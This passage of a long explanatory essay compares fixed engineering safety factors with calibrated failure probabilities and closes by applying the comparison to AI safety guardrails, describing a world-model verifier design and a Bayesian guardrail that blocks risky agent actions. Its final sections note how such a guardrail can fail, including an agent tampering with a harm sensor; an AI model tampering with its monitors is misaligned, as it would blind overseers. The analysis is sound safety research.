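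Checking works better, at least in simulation. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, divided the design of a concrete beam into small tasks, such as looking up a rule or calculating a formula. They gave each task a probability of error and a distribution for the size of the error. The probability of an error in calculating a formula ranged from about 1 in 39,000 for routine work to 1 in 50 when the engineer had to reason from first principles. The simulation repeated the design thousands of times, passed each error on to the later tasks, and tested whether the finished beam could carry its load.

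Without any checking, 78% of the simulated designs had the right amount of steel in the top of the beam. That share rose to 85% when designers checked their own work and to 89% when a superior checked it too. For a single beam designed by an experienced designer, the superior's check reduced the failure probability from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000. The failure probability was nearly the same with an inexperienced designer, perhaps because the task was simple.

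This is the simulation in Proske and Schmid's list. De Haan and colleagues based the error probabilities partly on judgement and wrote that the results are useful only relative to each other. The fivefold effect of a second check is therefore more informative than the failure probabilities. For comparison, the steel floor beam in the earlier example would have to be about 9% stronger to make failures caused by ordinary scatter five times less likely.

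Errors may also explain why collapse rates differ so much between countries. Proske and Schmid found worryingly high rates in various developing countries, which many authors attribute to human error and lack of training. If that is right, Proske and Schmid argue, a safety concept that leaves out human error only partly applies there.

### How two errors can cancel

Hidden reserves of strength lower the real failure rate, and gross errors raise it. A calculation that ignores both can still produce the right total, as in this invented example with yearly failures per million structures:

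| Situation | Computed failures | Real failures from ordinary scatter | Real failures from gross errors | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| A more accurate strength formula removes the hidden reserve | 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Better checking halves the errors instead | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the computed and observed totals agree, although the calculation overestimates failures from scatter tenfold and misses nine tenths of the actual failures. Anyone who took the agreement as proof of the model would be wrong about the effect of both changes, because the computed rate stays at 10 while the real rate nearly doubles in one case and nearly halves in the other.

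The reserve needed for this is small. If the steel floor beam with a β of 3.0 were about 12% stronger than recorded, it would be ten times less likely to fail. Conservative formulas and support from neighbouring members could easily supply that much. Proske adds that laboratories often test beams without the floor slab that would stiffen them in a building, and that engineers sometimes discover the reserve when they load-test a real structure.

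The survey percentages give a rough idea of how large the cancellation might be. If gross errors cause 60% to 90% of building collapses, ordinary scatter causes only 0.3 to 1.3 of the 3.3 collapses per million buildings per year. The computed median of 10.6 is then 8 to 32 times the rate of collapses from ordinary scatter, which are the only ones it is meant to describe, compared with 3.2 times the total rate. This is only an illustration, because the surveys and the collapse rates cover different structures and countries, but it suggests that the calculations are considerably more conservative about loads and strengths than the totals imply, and that they give little information about the most common failures.

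To test the model itself, engineers need to compare predictions for individual structures with what happened to them, under loads they can estimate.

### Oil platforms in the path of hurricanes

Five hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico between 1992 and 2005 provided such a test. A fixed oil platform is usually a deck on a steel lattice, called a jacket, anchored to the seabed by piles. American engineers design these platforms with RP 2A, a standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API). After a hurricane, weather specialists reconstruct the waves at each site, and engineers can check whether their calculations would have predicted the damage, without waiting hundreds of thousands of years for enough failures.

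Energo Engineering's *Assessment of Fixed Offshore Platform Performance in Hurricanes Andrew, Lili and Ivan* (2005) lists 28 platforms destroyed in Andrew (1992), 7 in Lili (2002) and 7 in Ivan (2004), not counting simple single-column structures. Losses were much larger in 2005, when Katrina and Rita passed over about 3,000 of the Gulf's 4,000 platforms, destroyed 116 and seriously damaged another 163, according to Energo's *Assessment of Fixed Offshore Platform Performance in Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2007). Nobody died, because the operators had evacuated their crews.

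These losses also show how badly the 3/n rule can fail when failures are not independent. The 2005 report lists no platforms destroyed by hurricanes from 1993 to 2001. For a fleet of 4,000, that is 36,000 platform-years, so the rule would put the yearly rate below 1 in 12,000. Over the next four years, hurricanes destroyed 130 platforms, or about 1 in 120 per year. The estimate was so far off because the rule assumes each platform-year is an independent trial, and these platforms were all exposed to the same few storms.

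Age explains many of the losses. Most of the platforms destroyed in 2005 dated from the 1960s and 1970s, when design rules were weak or did not yet exist. Many had low decks, and a wave that hits the deck pushes against a much larger area than one that passes through the open lattice below. *Reassessment of offshore platforms* gives the same explanation for the collapses in Andrew, and also finds that the vast majority of platforms survived undamaged. Katrina and Rita also destroyed nine platforms built since 2000. API had allowed lower standards where a failure would have limited consequences, and these nine were designed for storms expected once in 50 or 15 years instead of once in 100.

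By contrast, none of the newest high-consequence platforms suffered major damage, although about 24 of them were in the storms' path. Energo Engineering concluded that this validated the platforms' design rules. Among 189 older platforms in the highest category, the storms destroyed 6 and seriously damaged 20. If the new platforms had been equally vulnerable, and the outcomes independent, there would still have been a 46% chance that all 24 remained standing, but only about a 3% chance that all 24 also escaped major damage. The record is fairly good evidence that the newer platforms were tougher, but 24 platforms are too few to confirm a small failure probability.

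### Predicted and actual damage

For a closer test, Energo Engineering compared the sideways force of the waves on individual platforms with two computed strengths: the force at which the first part should give way, and the force at which the whole jacket should collapse. The two reports give these figures for twelve platforms, six from Ivan and six from Katrina and Rita. Comparing force and strength gives a prediction for each:

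| Prediction from the calculation | Actually destroyed | Actually damaged | Actually undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed (7 platforms) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Damaged (2 platforms) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Undamaged (3 platforms) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The calculation was right for five platforms, too pessimistic for four and too optimistic for three. One platform had a computed collapse strength of 3,070 kips but survived an estimated load of 4,035 kips undamaged. Another had a computed damage threshold of 1,337 kips but was damaged at an estimated 999 kips.

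Engineers summarised such results in a bias factor, B:

true R/Q = B × computed R/Q

Here Q is the greatest load on the platform in the storm. If B is above 1, the calculation is conservative. The engineers first assumed that B averages 1.0, with a coefficient of variation of 0.30. They then updated this estimate with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to values of B that make the observed outcome more likely. The platform that survived 4,035 kips raised the average to 1.23, and the one damaged at 999 kips lowered it to 0.77.

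Combining the platforms gave a B of 1.09 for Andrew, 1.24 for Lili, 1.00 for Ivan, and 1.06 for Katrina and Rita together. B for all five hurricanes was 1.09, so after allowing for the known safety factors, platforms were on average about 9% stronger relative to their loads than the API method predicted. *Hurricane Andrew Effects on Offshore Platforms*, a project summary from the American offshore safety regulator, BSEE, records that the calibration after Andrew became part of API's rules for assessing existing platforms.

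An average bias of 9% is good for a method that has to predict both waves and the behaviour of steel, but it comes from only 24 platforms, and the engineers did not choose them at random. Owners pay for detailed analysis mainly when a platform is damaged and they need to plan repairs, so platforms that survived as predicted are underrepresented. Energo Engineering expected that including more of them would raise B. The selection also explains why all three platforms in the bottom row of the table were damaged. Hundreds of undamaged platforms that nobody analysed might also belong in that row.

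The estimated loads are also uncertain. After Ivan, inspectors found wave damage on decks that the reconstructed waves should not have reached. When the engineers raised the standard measure of wave height by three feet, B for Ivan rose from 1.00 to 1.14. An error of a few feet in wave height therefore matters more than the whole 9% correction. Even that correction can greatly reduce the failure probability, depending on the scatter. It would cut the probability to about a fifth for the steel floor beam, but only to about half for a structure with the same β of 3.0 and a combined uncertainty of 0.40.

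A single bias factor can also hide differences between parts of a structure. *Development of bias in analytical predictions based on behavior of platforms* reports that the engineers who studied Andrew eventually calculated separate factors for the jacket, for sideways pile failure and for vertical pile failure, in which piles are pushed down or pulled out. The three differed significantly. In the Ivan study, the factor for vertical pile failure was about 1.4. Calculations regularly predicted that foundations would fail first, but inspectors found almost no foundation failures in any of the hurricanes. Two were reported after Katrina and Rita but not confirmed, and when divers examined a similar leaning platform, they found that its piles had held and the jacket had broken just above the seabed.

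The platforms also had reserve strength that ordinary design calculations leave out. According to *Risk assessment in offshore standards with new metocean criteria*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore, the typical platform failed at no less than twice its design load. When one brace yields, others take some of its load, which adds about 40% to the strength. The collapse calculations behind the bias factors already include this effect, so a designer who used only the ordinary checks would have underestimated the platforms' strength by much more than 9%.

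The hurricanes exposed a larger problem with the design loads. *Responses to hurricanes significant, diverse, widespread* (Ward, O'Conner and colleagues, 2007) reports that conditions in Ivan, Katrina and Rita exceeded the design criteria at many locations. Adding Ivan alone to the historical record raised the estimated 100-year wave height by about three feet in some water depths. In 2007, API published new design conditions that were generally more severe in the central Gulf and about the same elsewhere.

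Earlier storms had led to similar revisions. After Hurricane Hilda in 1964, when some platforms were still designed for only a 25-year wave, several operators began to design for a 100-year wave. API issued the first edition of RP 2A in 1969, the year of Hurricane Camille. Each revision changed engineers' assumptions about the sea. A β calculated for the central Gulf before Ivan would have been too high even with a perfect strength formula, because the calculation underestimated how often severe waves occur or how high they are.

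## Why do some fields keep fixed safety factors?

Calibration spread through the codes for buildings and bridges, but mechanical engineers adopted it only partly. Zentuti, Booker and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* (2018) that after more than fifty years of probabilistic methods, a "deterministic culture still dominates many engineering domains". The reasons they give are the cost of collecting data, the statistics and computing that engineers have to master, and the difficulty companies have justifying the training.

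One example is a forged steel foot pedal that must survive 1,000 presses. The usual safety factor of 3 requires a pedal 33 mm deep, while a probabilistic calculation gives 22 mm. If the width stays the same, bending strength grows with the square of the depth, so the thinner pedal has a safety factor of only about 1.3. It uses a third less steel, but engineers can be confident that it is safe only if they know how hard drivers press, including the few who stamp on the pedal in a panic. A manufacturer without that information has a good reason to keep the factor of 3.

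### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aircraft designers start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect an aircraft to meet in service. The structure must carry this load without permanent damage and 1.5 times this load without breaking. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Factor of safety* (1970), makes the 1.5 factor a legal requirement for American transport aircraft. Regulators set an explicit probability for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, one in a billion flight hours, but the strength rule is not based on such a probability.

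Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history written for the US Air Force, trace the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft to flight tests. In the 1920s engineers assumed a factor of about 2, expecting that an aircraft built to break at 12 g would seldom exceed 6 g. Pilots soon went well beyond half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter with a design limit of 8.5 g. By the early 1930s aircraft were flying at two thirds of their design load or more, apparently without harm. If a structure breaks at its full design load, flying at two thirds of that load leaves a factor of 1.5. The Army Air Corps applied this factor to tail loads in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in 1934.

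The tests alone could not have determined the safety factor. In one programme, engineers measured tail loads of about two thirds of the design values. A 1930 report assumed that the proper factor was 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A later report assumed a factor of 1.5 and treated the same measurements as support for it.

The safety factor of 1.5 began as an opinion about what was typical of flight operations, according to A. Epstein, who helped write the Air Corps rules. Many engineers believe it is the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to its yield strength. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) rejects this explanation, because the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails when it began using the alloy with that ratio. The aluminium alloy in common use at the time had a ratio of 1.7.

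The Air Force later tried to replace this opinion with a probability. From the late 1950s it paid for several studies of reliability-based design, but the data for missiles never became available, and missiles kept a fixed factor of 1.25. Reliability was also hard to prove. A manufacturer can show that an airframe meets the 1.5 rule by loading one in a test rig, but it would have to load about three million without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million would fail. One of the Air Force's studies rejected purely statistical requirements because nobody could measure reliability accurately enough to write it into a contract.

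Lowering the safety factor would also reduce structural weight by a smaller proportion than the factor itself. Zipay and colleagues use a formula derived from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power of 0.604. By this formula, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save about 10%. Muller and Schmid add that the rules on fatigue and damage require extra material, which can cancel these savings.

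Lowering the safety factor increases the risk of failure proportionally more than it reduces the weight. Zipay and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, the limit load is three standard deviations from the centre, and every airframe breaks at exactly the required strength. With a factor of 1.5, the airframe breaks at a load of 4.5 standard deviations, and the probability of reaching that load is about 1 in 290,000. The probability rises to about 1 in 75,000 with a factor of 1.4 and 1 in 11,000 with 1.25. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% of the weight but makes failure about four times as likely.

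NASA accepts a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, where weight matters even more, and partly compensates for the lower factor by controlling the loads. For example, engineers update the flight software on launch day to suit the wind. The Air Force also once accepted an engine inlet duct that broke at 1.3 times the limit pressure, because the pressure in a dive could not exceed the design value.

Better computers have not settled whether safety factors should be lowered. Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann (1987), in *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters*, note that engineers can now predict loads and stresses more accurately, which might justify a lower factor. Opponents can answer that designers use the same accuracy to remove material that cruder methods would have left. Muller and Schmid cite a study of multi-span structures in which simplified analysis called for up to 70% more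 steel than rigorous analysis. That extra steel may have provided much of the real margin, and a designer with a better computer removes it without changing the official factor.

### Pressure vessels: smaller margins without a target

A fixed factor can still change. The American code for pressure vessels, such as boilers and chemical reactors, sets a design margin, the ratio of the metal's tensile strength to the stress the code allows. Under the basic rules, Division 1, this margin fell from 5 to 4 by the 1950s and to 3.5 in 1999. Under Division 2, which requires more analysis and inspection, it fell from 3.0 to 2.4 in 2007. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) led to proposals to lower the margin in stages to as low as 1.8, with changes to the design and construction rules each time.

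The required wall thickness of a cylindrical vessel is about the pressure times the radius, divided by the allowed stress. Where tensile strength governs the design, lowering the safety factor from 3.0 to 2.4 makes the wall 20% thinner, and lowering it to 1.8 would make it 40% thinner. The pressure vessel committees reduced the margin as steel, welding and inspection improved. Bakeer and Jäger made a similar trade for masonry, but they calculated how much margin each check was worth. The committees relied on judgement and a good record, and the code doesn't give a probability of bursting before or after the change.

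### Wind turbines and nuclear pipes

Wind turbine engineers did calibrate their factors. Their main standard, IEC 61400-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers loads in detail but leaves much of the strength calculation to other standards, such as the Eurocodes. Designers who combined these standards could make some parts too weak and others needlessly strong. For the 2019 fourth edition, *Safety Factors* (Sørensen and Toft, 2014) recommended a target annual failure probability of 5 in 10,000, or a β of 3.3.

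This target allows about 18 times as many failures per year as the American target for buildings under gravity loads. Sørensen and Toft assume that a broken turbine kills nobody, that its owner replaces it, and that extra steel noticeably raises the price of electricity. Unmanned offshore platforms have the same target. Proske's observed rate for turbines is 94 collapses per million per year, about a fifth of the 500 that the target would allow. However, the target applies to single components, which can fail without the turbine collapsing.

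Sørensen and Toft set the load factor at 1.35 and then solved for the strength factors that would reach the target. For a steel part that fails by yielding, they assumed a coefficient of variation of 0.05 for the steel and another 0.05 for the strength formula, which gave a factor of 1.18. Such parts are about 10% stronger than the formula predicts, so they divided 1.18 by 1.1 and rounded the result to 1.1. They set the factor at 1.2 for reinforcing bars, which have no such reserve, and at 1.3 for concrete in compression, because test specimens don't come from the finished structure.

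More scatter in the material's strength can lower the safety factor, even though the part has to be bigger. If the coefficient of variation for strength rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the factor falls from 1.18 to 1.13. This happens because the nominal strength is set so that one specimen in twenty falls below it, and more scatter lowers that value so much that a smaller factor is enough.

Nielsen, Toft and Violato (2023), in *Risk-Based Assessment of the Reliability Level for Extreme Limit States*, checked the standard's factors against a newer set of statistics and found annual β values from about 2.9 to 3.4. The low end looks like a failure to meet the target, but it depends on the period:

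| Steel part under | β in the first year | Chance of failure in the first year | Chance of failure over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, load factor 1.25 | 2.87 | 1 in 490 | 1 in 120 |
| Storm with the turbine parked, load factor 1.35 | 3.29 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 93 |

The part in normal operation is four times as likely as the storm-loaded part to fail in its first year, but less likely to fail over 25 years. Operating loads vary little from year to year, so a part that survives the first year is probably strong enough for the rest. Storm loads vary a lot, so a part that survives one winter could still fail in a later one.

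Nielsen and colleagues conclude that a β of 2.9 is about right for normal operation. This result depends partly on the old target, because they could not estimate the cost of extra strength directly. Instead, they chose the cost that makes 3.3 the best β for storms and applied that cost to the other loads.

IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2025), a technical specification, gives turbine designers methods for calculating reliability directly instead of using safety factors. The main standard still relies on factors for its ordinary checks, according to BSI's *Wind energy generation systems*.

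Nuclear engineers also calculate failure probabilities for pipes. They use computer codes based on fracture mechanics, which describes how a crack grows until the pipe leaks or breaks. *Application of Failure Event Data to Benchmark Probabilistic Structural Mechanics Computer Codes* (Simonen, Gosselin and colleagues, 2007) compared two such codes, PRAISE and PRO-LOCA, with a database of cracks, leaks and ruptures at working plants. The calculations covered fatigue and stress corrosion, in which a corrosive environment and steady stress together crack the metal.

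The codes correctly gave relatively high failure probabilities to components that had failed in service, but the predicted frequencies tended to be much higher than the observed ones. Simonen and colleagues found that uncertainties in the models and their inputs were large enough to explain the difference, and the small number of failures made the observed rates uncertain too. The codes were evidently better at identifying vulnerable pipes than at predicting how often they would fail. Their ability to identify vulnerable pipes was only partly tested, however, because the comparison used materials and conditions with known failures and so could not show how often the codes wrongly flag a sound pipe.

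### Dangers that have no probability

Some defenders of fixed factors think more data would not be enough. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five things engineers expect a safety factor to cover: higher loads than they foresaw, weaker materials than they foresaw, errors in the theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can measure scatter in loads and materials. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the calculation, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

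Hansson imagines a ship whose designer has calculated that it is practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, so an economist would leave them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer would keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would be disastrous.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) regard probabilistic analysis and safety factors as complementary. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly good for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves. But they think that most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and that engineers need safety factors against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

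Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that doesn't harm animals, divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again to protect the most sensitive people. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, point out that nobody can ethically test a chemical on people to learn how harm increases with dose, so there is little data to calibrate these factors against. They defend the factors as practical rules for deciding with incomplete data, but concede that people keep them partly because they seem to work, and that this impression may rest on scarce information.

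Engineers disagree about what their safety factors cover. Zipay and colleagues insist that the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, but not faulty analysis, bad design, weak material or manufacturing mistakes. But when a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering the factor in 1939, he dropped the idea after hearing that it covered fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis, among other things.

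Extra metal adds strength regardless of why it was added, so Hansson is right that a margin can help against an error nobody foresaw. But margin taken up by one problem isn't available for another. If a storm loads a wing to 1.4 times its limit load, almost no margin is left to make up for a mistake in the stress analysis.

### The same tests, different tails

Another reason Hansson distrusts calculated probabilities is that, like the curves for snow, strength curves that fit the same tests can differ enormously in the tail, where failures occur.

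Suppose that a part has to carry a constant load and that its average strength is twice that load, with a coefficient of variation of 0.15. An engineer tests fifty specimens and considers three common curves, all with this average and this scatter:

| Assumed curve for strength | Specimens in fifty expected below 80% of the average | Chance that a part is too weak for its load |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 | 1 in 2,300 |
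| Gamma | 4.2 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Lognormal | 3.9 | 1 in 410,000 |

Three, four or five weak specimens would each be consistent with all three curves, yet the normal curve gives a failure probability almost 180 times that of the lognormal. More testing would help only slowly, because even if the normal curve were correct, the engineer would need about 2,300 tests on average to find one specimen weak enough to fail.

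The choice of curve changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of 180, but it changes the amount of material needed by a factor of less than 1.5. To bring the failure probability down to 1 in 100,000, the part's average strength must be 2.8 times the load with the normal curve, 2.1 times with the gamma and 1.9 times with the lognormal. An engineer who can't tell which curve is right can choose 2.8 and meet the target under all three, if the extra weight and cost are acceptable.

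### The welds at Northridge

Choosing a different curve does not help when the calculation leaves out a type of failure. On 17 January 1994, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Northridge in Los Angeles. Many buildings in the area had steel moment frames, in which welds join the beams rigidly to the columns. Engineers expected the ends of the beams to bend and yield in a strong earthquake, absorbing energy while the welds held.

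In more than a hundred of these buildings, inspectors instead found brittle fractures at the joints between beams and columns. Some joints had cracked before the beams yielded. The weld metal was often brittle, and steel strips that welders had left in place created notches where cracks could start.

The beams were also often stronger than specified. In an ordinary calculation of β, stronger steel always makes a beam safer, but in these frames a stronger beam yielded later and so put more force on the weld. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards had used a β of 4.5 for welds so that the welds would outlast the members they joined. That value was based on how weld strength varies around its usual value, so it didn't apply to welds that snapped in a way the calculation hadn't considered.

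Northridge is strong evidence for Hansson's claim about unknown mechanisms, but weaker evidence for fixed factors. Engineers had designed most of the damaged frames by the older allowable-stress method, and its margins did not prevent the fractures either. The fractures did not cause any building to collapse, because the frames had many joints and could redistribute the load. The remedy was to test joints rather than to increase the safety factor. Researchers tested full-size joints under repeated bending, and American rules now require joint designs for such frames to pass similar tests. Aircraft have long had a similar safeguard, because a manufacturer that loads a whole airframe to 1.5 times its limit load may discover a weakness that nobody thought to calculate.

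### Does a fixed factor avoid the problem?

With a fixed factor, an engineer doesn't have to state a failure probability, but the uncertainty about the tail remains. The average strength of the part in the example is twice its load, which many engineers would call a safety factor of 2. Its failure probability is still between 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 410,000, or outside that range if none of the three curves is right.

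*Probability based load criteria for the design of nuclear structures*, a review from Brookhaven National Laboratory, also argues that because committees chose the traditional factors subjectively, the reliability of the resulting structures may be "unknown and nonuniform". Engineers who write down a probability must at least state what they assumed about loads and strengths, and critics can then challenge each assumption.

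A calculated probability can also be useful when it is wrong as a forecast. Like the National Bureau of Standards, Sørensen and Toft treat β as a "notional" number, which they use to make design rules consistent. For this to work, everyone has to use the same conventions. Suppose that a second part also has twice the strength its load requires, but its coefficient of variation is 0.12 instead of 0.15:

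| Curve for both parts | First part (0.15) | Second part (0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 65,000 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 210 million |

The second part is safer when the same curve, lognormal or normal, is used for both parts. But if one manufacturer uses the lognormal curve for the first part and another uses the normal curve for the second, the second part appears about six times as likely to fail. Code committees therefore specify the curves as well as the target failure probability.

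Shared conventions have limits too. They rank designs only by the dangers included in the calculation, so a welded frame and a bolted one can have the same β even if one has an undiscovered weakness. They can also rank two materials wrongly if one has a heavier tail than the convention assumes. Engineers therefore don't rely on reliability methods alone. Vrouwenvelder writes that these methods should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, yet in practice engineers still add other safeguards, such as robustness design, which means arranging a structure so that it stays up after losing a part, whatever caused the loss.

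## What does pessimism mean in an AI safety world model, and how is it set?

An engineer who can't tell which strength curve is right can size a part for the worst of them. Some AI researchers want to use world models similarly, by raising the estimate of harm above the best guess before they let an AI system act. This pessimism acts like a safety factor.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

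*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general design with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification. The verifier supports its result with a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

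For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other road users. The guarantee applies only to what the model describes, so if the model has no cyclists, a safety proof doesn't cover them. The proposal therefore requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate those effects. It also recommends safeguards outside the calculation, such as a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong and a backup controller that can stop the car safely.

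Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this level of assurance, because testers can miss rare failures and conditions can change after the test. In their example, a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that is too generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. By the 3/n rule, a million miles without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below three per million.

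Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. It also argues that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, and that reliable planning implies accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker, because an AI system might have an accurate model that no human can inspect, and it could cause serious harm by accident without planning anything.

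### The comparison with bridges

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what quantitative safety work can achieve. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The rate therefore fell more than sixtyfold. They cite David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge for the first figure and a 2014 work by Cook for the second.

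The modern figure is plausible, since Proske's observed rate of 117 collapses per million bridges per year is about 0.12% per decade. The 1870s figure of 25% is harder to reconcile with his data. He estimates that bridge collapse rates fall by a factor of about 5 per century, which would put the rate 150 years ago at about 1.3% per decade. His extrapolation is rough, but 25% is nearly twenty times higher and may describe an unusually bad group of bridges.

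Probabilistic calibration can explain very little of the fall in the bridge failure rate. Calibrated safety factors reached bridge codes only in the late twentieth century, and the first American edition dates from 1994. Even if bridges built under that edition made up a third of all American bridges by 2014 and none had ever collapsed, the older bridges would have had a failure rate only 1.5 times the overall rate. The new code would then explain a factor of 1.5 in a more than 60-fold fall. Its real contribution was probably smaller, because its target was based on the average reliability of existing girders, and rivers cause most collapses.

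Engineers therefore made bridges much safer mainly by learning how bridges fail, while using fixed safety factors with no stated probability of failure. This is consistent with the paper's wording, which credits theory in general. But the paper uses the example to argue for quantified guarantees, which bridge engineers didn't have during most of the improvement.

### How pessimism enters a model

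A designer can replace a single prediction with a set of possible behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, who are too complicated to predict accurately with a model that humans can understand. A car's world model might allow a pedestrian to wait, walk or run, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in all three cases. The set can also contain probabilities. If the chance that the pedestrian steps into the road is between 1% and 5%, the verifier uses whichever value is worst for safety.

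This approach suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the possibilities. But it gives no way to calculate how much safety the set provides, so a designer who adds a fourth behaviour can't tell how much safer the car becomes.

Designers can also put a limit on the model's error. Suppose that the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, and that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

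(1 − ε)^n

With 1,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a probability of about 90%. Reaching 99% would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The real probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. The paper gives this formula as a simple illustration, and someone would still have to determine ε.

If there are several complete theories of how the world works, the designer can use the most alarming one that is still plausible. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards, often use the simpler method of reducing an action's predicted reward when that prediction is uncertain.

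### A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed the worst-theory approach into a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. They explain the idea with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, they may outvote the one who is right, so they act on the highest estimate of harm from any member. This can't underestimate the danger, because the correct estimate is one of those they considered.

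A large set of theories will always include some that predict disaster from everything, so the guardrail needs a plausibility cut-off, α. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the theory predicts the data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its updated probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

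Here is an invented example with five theories about one proposed action:

| Theory | Plausibility | Plausibility divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1% |
| D | 0.015 | 0.015 | 30% |
| E | 0.005 | 0.005 | 60% |

With α at 0.1, only A and B pass, and the guardrail's estimate of harm is 0.2%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds C and raises the estimate to 1%. At 0.01, D also passes and the estimate rises to 30%, and at 0.001 it is 60%. With a 5% threshold, the guardrail allows the action at the first two settings and blocks it at the other two.

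The average over all five theories, weighted by plausibility, is 0.9%. With α at 0.1, the "worst-case" estimate is lower than this average because the cut-off removes the theories that contribute most of the risk. A guardrail of this kind is reliably pessimistic only when α is small.

How small it must be depends on how badly the data can mislead. A run of unusual observations can make even the true theory look implausible. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that the true theory's plausibility ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. They compare the inverse of that plausibility to the price of a stock that is never expected to rise. The chance that such a stock ever reaches 100 times its starting price is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise people could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price.

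The running total never exceeds 1, so a theory always passes the cut-off if its plausibility is at least α. If

α < δ × prior on the true theory

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory passes at every step. The guardrail's estimate is then never below the true probability of harm. If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and δ is 0.01, α must be below 0.00001.

This inequality connects a pessimism setting to a probability, as the formulas for load factors do. But δ is the chance that the guardrail's upper limit on harm ever fails, not the chance of harm. The inequality also requires the prior on the true theory, which nobody can look up without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory isn't in the set, its prior is zero and no α is small enough.

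The paper also has a simpler version without α. It multiplies each theory's plausibility by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the largest product, which is D in the example. This version needs independent observations from the same source, but an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't provide them. Even with such data, the result holds only after "enough" observations, and the theorem doesn't specify how many that is.

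A low α also helps when the records of harm can be wrong. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, no data can distinguish them, so a sufficiently low α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the first theory, even though it was right.

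### Ten levers, one of which may explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, known as a ten-armed bandit. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent sees a lever's features but has to learn the list from the rewards, which also vary randomly. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore seeks the same high rewards that can cause an explosion, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

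The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with different values of α and of the threshold. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent died often. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, even with a lenient threshold, so there were few deaths but little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the plain average over theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

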